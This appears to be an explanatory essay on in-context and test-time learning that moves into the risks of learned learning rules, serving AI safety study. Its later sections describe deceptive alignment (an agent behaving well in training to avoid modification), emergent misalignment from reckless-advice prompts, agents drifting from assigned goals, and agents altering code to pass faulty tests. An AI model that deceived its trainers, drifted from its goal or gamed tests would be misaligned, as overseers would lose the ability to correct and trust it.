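Context and weights are not always separate, because some networks have weights that change as they process input. Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks with these "fast weights" in the early 1990s. The network's slow weights, which are set by training, determine how the fast weights change.

In the simplest version, the network turns each item into a key k and a value v, and adds their product to a matrix S that starts at zero. It later reads the matrix with a query q:

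write: S ← S + v kᵀ

read: Sq = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·q)

Linear attention computes the sum on the right. A linear-attention layer can therefore be described either as attending to all the earlier items or as keeping a fixed-size matrix that it updates after every item. In the first description, the stored values are activations. In the second, they are the weights of a small network that the layer trains as it processes the sequence.

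Suppose the network stores the value 2 under the key (1, 0) and the value 3 under (0, 1). Then S = (2, 3), and the query (1, 0) returns 2. If the first value later changes to 5, the simple rule adds it to the old one, and the same query returns 7. The delta rule prevents this by writing only the difference between the new value and what the matrix already returns:

S ← S + (v − Sk) kᵀ

The difference is 5 − 2 = 3, so S becomes (5, 3) and the query returns 5. This update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖v − Sk‖², with a step size of 1. A network that uses this update is designed to train a linear model on its context, whereas von Oswald and colleagues found such a procedure inside trained networks.

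The matrix has a fixed size, so long texts take less computation to process, but this also limits how much it can hold. If each key is a list of 100 numbers, at most 100 keys can be at right angles to each other. If the matrix stores more items than that, at least some of them interfere with each other.

Dherin and colleagues showed that a similar description applies to ordinary transformers, where the context acts like a temporary correction ΔW to the feed-forward weights. Take

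W = [1 3; 2 1], a = (1, 0), d = (0, 2)

where a is what attention passes on for the query alone and d is what the context adds. The block computes W(a + d) = (7, 4). The correction ΔW = [6 0; 2 0] gives the same result without the context, because (W + ΔW)a is also (7, 4).

Such a correction has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, 2,000 numbers determine all million entries of the correction, while ordinary training can change every entry separately. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result and again found a rank-one update, but left the analysis of models trained on language for later.

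The correction changes with the query, unlike the matrix S in a fast-weight network. If a had been (0, 1) and d the same, the correction would have been [0 6; 0 2].

### Training during use

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it is in use. It needs no human labels because the input supplies the training signal. A language model might read a long document in chunks, take a gradient step after each one to predict its words better, and continue with the updated weights. It could drop the earlier chunks from its context and still retain some of their content. In another design, the hidden state of a recurrent layer is the weights of a small network, and the layer takes a training step on each item it reads. In the simplest case, the delta rule, the small network is linear.

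The outer loop can prepare a model for test-time training by training its starting weights, as in MAML. Faisal credits test-time adaptation, along with symbolic reasoning, for progress in the 2026 ARC competitions. Asawa and colleagues note that researchers usually judge test-time training by next-word prediction, by how well a model absorbs new facts, or by accuracy on a new task with its own training set. None of these measures directly tests whether a system improves over a series of related problems, and Continual Learning Bench has not yet included test-time training methods.

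These designs differ in what changes the stored information and in how long it lasts.

| Where the information is stored | What changes it | When the model loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values in attention | Every new item adds an entry | When the context ends or overflows |
| Fast-weight matrix | Every new item modifies the matrix | When later items interfere or the state is reset |
| Weights under test-time training | Gradient steps on the current input | When the developer restores the old weights or later steps overwrite them |
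| Ordinary weights | Training before release | When further training overwrites them |

Test-time training counts as continual learning only if the model keeps its weight changes. If the developer restores the original weights after every document, the model forgets as completely as any in-context learner. Keeping the changes allows learning to last, but each new update can damage what earlier ones stored.

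### Learners running at different speeds

*Nested Learning* treats all of these as one kind of system. It describes a model as a set of learners, each of which compresses its own stream of data and updates at its own rate. When an ordinary transformer is in use, attention responds to every item and the feed-forward weights never change, so the model has only the two extremes of update rate. The paper also describes training as a form of in-context learning, with the entire training data as the context.

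The same description applies to optimisers, the procedures that adjust weights during training. Gradient descent with momentum, for example, keeps a running average of recent gradients and uses it to update the weights. Behrouz and his co-authors regard this average as a small memory with its own learning rule, inside the larger process that trains the network.

To fill the gap between the extremes, the proposed continuum memory system replaces a transformer's feed-forward part with several blocks that update at different rates. Suppose three blocks update every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens. Over 4,096 tokens, the first changes 256 times, the second 16 times and the third once. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it stored, while the slow one retains information for longer. If the fast block overwrites something, the model may be able to recover part of it from a slower one.

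Hope combines this memory with a sequence model that learns its own update rule. The reported results are promising for learning new languages, adding new categories to a classifier, answering questions about a new collection of texts, and finding information in long contexts. These tests support the design more than the theory behind it. A model with several update rates could work well even if describing every component as a learner adds nothing, and that description fits models that learn badly as easily as models that learn well. Training otherwise identical models with one, two and four update rates, with equal memory and computation, would show how much the intermediate speeds contribute.

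## What are the risks of learning algorithms that nobody designed?

A model that keeps learning in use can behave differently after a month than it did when its developers tested it. Developers can read a learning rule that a programmer wrote and work out how it handles unfamiliar data. If the rule emerged from training, they have to infer it from the model's behaviour or trace it inside the network. Some AI safety researchers worry that such a model could come to pursue something its developers never intended.

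### Mesa-optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

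Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that lower the loss. If it produces a network that also searches, for example by comparing plans, then the network is an optimiser too. Hubinger and his co-authors call the training process the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The base objective is the loss or reward used in training, and the mesa-objective is the one used in the network's own search. Programmers specify the base objective, but training selects networks only by how well they perform, so it may keep any mesa-objective that leads to good performance.

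Suppose an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a maze with a blue door and a red vase, an agent that looks for red things would skilfully find its way to the vase.

Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways in which the two objectives can differ while training results look good:

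- **Proxy alignment:** The network optimises something that accompanied the base objective in training. A robot that values sweeping dusty floors cleans well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again.
- **Approximate alignment:** The network can't represent the base objective exactly, so it optimises something slightly different.
- **Suboptimality alignment:** The network's mistakes hide a wrong objective. A robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist will clean a room if it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt.

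"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) treats deceptive alignment as the most worrying case. In deceptive alignment, a network behaves well in training only to avoid modification. In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach corner B, but training rewards corner A. The agent goes through two training episodes and then three episodes without training. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can reach B in all three later ones. For this to happen, the agent must care about what happens after its weights change, know roughly what training rewards, and expect the threat of modification to end. The paper presents this danger as hypothetical and says that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

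### Conditions that favour a learned search

Simple rules are enough for perfect play in noughts and crosses, so training has no reason to produce a search for that game. Hubinger and his co-authors expect search to become more useful as situations become more varied, and illustrate this with a small model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Training can spend P bits in total, and it costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of search by itself. If there are N situations and each needs a completely different policy, the optimisation available for each one is

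(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training uses ten bits to produce each bit of search, so f(x) = 10x. With five situations, adding one bit of search means each situation loses two bits of tuning and gains only one bit of search. With 1,000 situations, each loses 0.01 bits of tuning for the same gain.

They also expect search to be more likely when training favours compact solutions, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory makes search more likely by letting a network store intermediate results. Tasks that require predicting people might also encourage search, because a network that can model human planning might reuse that machinery for its own planning. Limits on computing time make search less likely, since they favour ready-made rules.

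This model explains why varied tasks favour a general procedure over many stored policies, but the procedure doesn't have to be a search. Counting heads and tails works for every coin, and an induction head can copy patterns that weren't in its training data, yet neither method uses search. The experiments on task diversity therefore support the argument for general procedures, but not for search in particular.

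### Adapting, searching and pursuing an objective

People often discuss adaptation, search and independent objectives together, but they can occur separately. A model adapts if its behaviour changes usefully with what it has observed. It searches if it compares options and selects one by its score. It pursues an objective of its own if its choices across many situations serve an aim that neither its developers nor its user gave it.

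| System | Adapts to a new task | Searches | Has an objective of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor that counts heads and tails | Yes | No | No |
| A route planner in a car | No | Yes | No |
| A maze agent that plans paths to red things | No | Yes | Yes |

The coin predictor improves with every flip but never compares options. The route planner may compare thousands of routes, but the driver chooses the destination, and the planner does nothing to make the driver go there. Transformer layers that take gradient steps on a regression problem also search in a loose sense, but only for coefficients that fit the examples. The maze agent has an unintended objective even though it learns nothing within a sequence.

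In-context learning shows that a network adapts, not that it is a mesa-optimiser with its own aims. The choices made by the bandit and maze networks of 2016 show only that they adapt, even though Hubinger and colleagues considered these networks the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimisers.

### How a learned learner could go wrong

The concern about learned learning rules doesn't depend on deception, or even on search. It has five steps:

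1. Training shapes the learning rule only through its results on the training tasks, with contexts of the lengths used in training.
2. In use, the model meets longer or stranger contexts. The rule still changes the model's behaviour after each new item, but training never corrected those changes.
3. An assistant has to infer from its context what it is supposed to achieve. In an unfamiliar context, it may settle on something else.
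4. If the model's skills still work there, it pursues the wrong aim competently instead of failing in an obvious way.
5. Tests with short contexts end before any of this happens.

Small networks provide evidence for the second step. For example, one transformer's error grew about a thousandfold when Agarwal and colleagues gave it longer sequences than those it was trained on.

Even a model that makes perfect inferences can pass a short test and go wrong later. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one that its user wants careful work, not fast work. Each message in a hurried project is slightly more typical of users who want speed, so it multiplies the odds in favour of speed by 1.1. After 50 messages, the odds still favour careful work by about 8,500 to one, so a tester would notice nothing. The odds reach one to one after about 145 messages, and after 200 they favour speed by about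 190 to one. If the user wanted careful work all along, the model has reached the wrong conclusion through many small, reasonable steps.

In their discussion of deceptive alignment, Hubinger and colleagues list a longer running time and access to more memories among the differences that could allow a model to detect that training is over.

### Objections to the concern

Shah's objection, that a well-trained policy will naturally depend on what it has observed, applies here too. Most such dependence is harmless, and an assistant that ignored its context would be useless. But the objection concerns tasks like those in training, so we can't use it to predict what a model will infer from a context far outside that range.

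A further objection is that a Bayesian predictor need not have goals. The coin predictor has no preference for heads, and a network trained on a single stream of text can learn to infer the text's source without acquiring a goal. This is a good reason not to assume that learners have goals, but it is less reassuring when the predictor controls an agent, because some of the sources it imitates do have them. If the context looks like the work of a trader who cares only about profit, the most likely next action is a profitable trade, and software connected to the model may carry it out.

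The distinction still matters because clearing the context removes an aim that the model inferred from it, but would not remove an objective stored in the weights.

The analogy with evolution is also open to question. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet it produced people who use contraception, so one optimiser can create another with a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, whereas evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. They point out that this indirect selection may favour compact solutions, such as a general ability to search.

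Early humans also had no way to learn about genes, so they couldn't have aimed at spreading them. A language model can be trained on text about machine learning, and its user can tell it what the task is. This makes it easier for the model to represent the right objective, but having information about what training rewards is also one of the conditions for deceptive alignment. The analogy with evolution shows that a mismatch is possible, but not how likely it is.

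### Learned planning in Sokoban

The best evidence that training can produce a search algorithm comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A 2019 DeepMind agent learned the game through model-free reinforcement learning. It is a recurrent network whose activations are laid out like the board, and it solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before its first move.

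In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of this kind and looked for plans in its activations. For each square, linear probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

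They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations to make the agent plan the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent itself took the long route 98.8% of the time and pushed a box along the long route 80.6% of the time. With random changes of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%, so the plans influenced what the agent did.

A network may have a plan without having searched for one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also found a plan that guided the agent's moves. They could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no scores for competing plans and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search.

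A later study of the same network did find a way of choosing between paths. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe how it works:

1. The network marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these into paths, one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last steps, so that another path can form.
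4. Where two paths compete, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased the information stored in the 59 sets of activations that hold these paths, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 sets reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path sets chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%. In a level with two equally good paths, both stayed active when the researchers cut the connections that let paths suppress each other.

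This is strong evidence of search in a broad sense, because the network develops competing paths and selects between them. But it doesn't show that the network learns a new task, since the whole board is visible, the rules never change, and the network only has to work out a solution.

The evidence for an objective is weaker. Taufeeque and his co-authors argue that the network is a mesa-optimiser because its learned values differ from the reward it received in training. The reward subtracted 0.1 points for each step, but the path activations don't record a path's length. The network usually chooses short paths anyway, because they connect a box to a target sooner. The difference is harmless, and the learned values still favour putting boxes on targets, as intended. The evidence for an unintended objective would be stronger if the network kept pursuing that objective when it conflicted with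 the reward.

The results may also depend on the game. Each square of the board has its own place in the network, which makes plans easier to represent and to find. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in another network design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Narrow examples that change conduct broadly

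Language models can adapt too broadly to the examples they are given. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues later reported that putting such examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the model's weights.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what causes the effect in prompts. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice on a single subject, either finance or sport, followed by one of 64 other questions. They presented the same advice either as an assistant's earlier answers or as excerpts from documents. Another model judged whether each answer was both coherent and seriously misaligned.

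With the advice presented as earlier answers, the rate of misaligned replies was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sport. With the advice presented as documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The difference remained when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. On those questions, the finance examples led to misaligned replies 28.6% of the time as earlier answers and 1.1% of the time as documents.

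GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show the effect. In Gemini, the finance effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, where the model refused more often. People who worry about long contexts in general would expect the opposite.

The experiment clearly shows adaptation, because a few examples changed how the model answered unrelated questions. It provides no evidence of search and little evidence of an objective. In a further test, prompts that asked the model to continue the bad behaviour produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message told the model to treat the text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each of the four versions was misaligned. This would be surprising if the examples had given the model a firm objective. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following could explain the pattern,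 since a model that complies with a request to continue bad behaviour will behave badly.

Another explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation in the case of further training. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that are linked to broad misbehaviour and exist before that training begins. Blocking these directions during training lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

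Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They found that questions brought out more misbehaviour when their representations were closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. They found no general direction for misalignment that carried over between models. Both studies changed the models' weights, so neither settles what happens when the bad examples are in a prompt. Testing the persona directions while a model reads such examples would be more direct.

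### Agents that drift from their assigned goal

Longer tasks test more directly whether an agent keeps its goal. In Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), *Technical Report*, language models managed a simulated share portfolio with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pushed them towards the other goal without ordering them to change.

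All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores (maximum 1) ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the models to ignore every other goal greatly reduced the drift, and the best agent then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Since the models drifted in both directions, a fixed hidden preference for one goal doesn't explain the results well. The drift was associated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context.

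Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total budget

If an agent with a budget of 100 puts 80 into the right shares and 20 into the wrong ones, its drift is 0.2. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted for 30 steps, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the share-trading experiments. A test that used only histories without drift would have missed this weakness.

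Confusion about the instructions probably caused some of this drift. GPT-5-mini often kept shares it should have sold when the instructions left out that the budget included shares it already held. It followed the goal consistently once that detail was added. Both studies show agents adapting to their history, but they don't show that the agents search or have objectives of their own. Arike and colleagues explicitly make no claim about internal states.

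Drift doesn't have to keep growing either. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared models with GPT-4.1 over many turns of conversation and found that the difference stayed bounded. But GPT-4.1's answers aren't necessarily correct, so a model that stays a stable distance from them could still be consistently wrong.

### Testing across context lengths

Developers can test how an agent's behavior changes with context length, as researchers already do for accuracy. They would ask the same final question after 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, then test contexts longer than any they expect in use. Averaging the results across lengths would hide a change from good behavior early in the context to bad behavior later.

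The type of context matters as much as its length, so each test should compare the effects of unrelated text, the model's own earlier work, and work by a weaker or careless model. If the model behaves worse after its own work but not after unrelated text of the same length, length alone is not the cause. Short contexts need testing too, since eight examples were enough to change Gemini's behavior.

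Detecting rare failures requires many trials. Zero failures in 105 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%. At that rate, an agent that handles a million sessions would fail in nearly 30,000 of them.

### Checking which aim the model has inferred

Developers often can't tell from ordinary tasks which aim a model has inferred, because several aims lead to the same action. They need to test the model on cases where those aims conflict. For example, a programming agent may have inferred that it should write correct software or that it should make the automatic tests pass. The developers could give it a faulty test that rejects correct code. An agent trying to write correct software should report the fault, while one trying to pass the tests may change the correct code. Developers should run this check at the start of a session and again after hours of work.

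It also helps to ask the model to state its goal, but the answer isn't enough, because Menon and colleagues found that models could identify the right goal and still fail to act on it. If a model acts on the wrong goal, developers can state the right one more explicitly and repeat the test. If the problem disappears, the original instructions were probably ambiguous.

### What interpretability can confirm

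In a small network, researchers can now find a plan, change it, and trace how the network chooses between paths. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, and its activations correspond to squares on a board. Large language models have billions of weights, and their activations have no such layout. Newer tools can translate some of these activations into readable descriptions, but a description of a goal doesn't prove that the goal controls the model's actions.

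Researchers test for search by changing an option's score and checking whether the model's choice changes. This test would confirm an objective only if the same kind of score guided the model in many different situations. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

Failing to find a search algorithm in a network is also weak evidence that there is none. In 2024, researchers looked for one in the Sokoban network and found none. A year later, a team that included several of them described one in the same weights.
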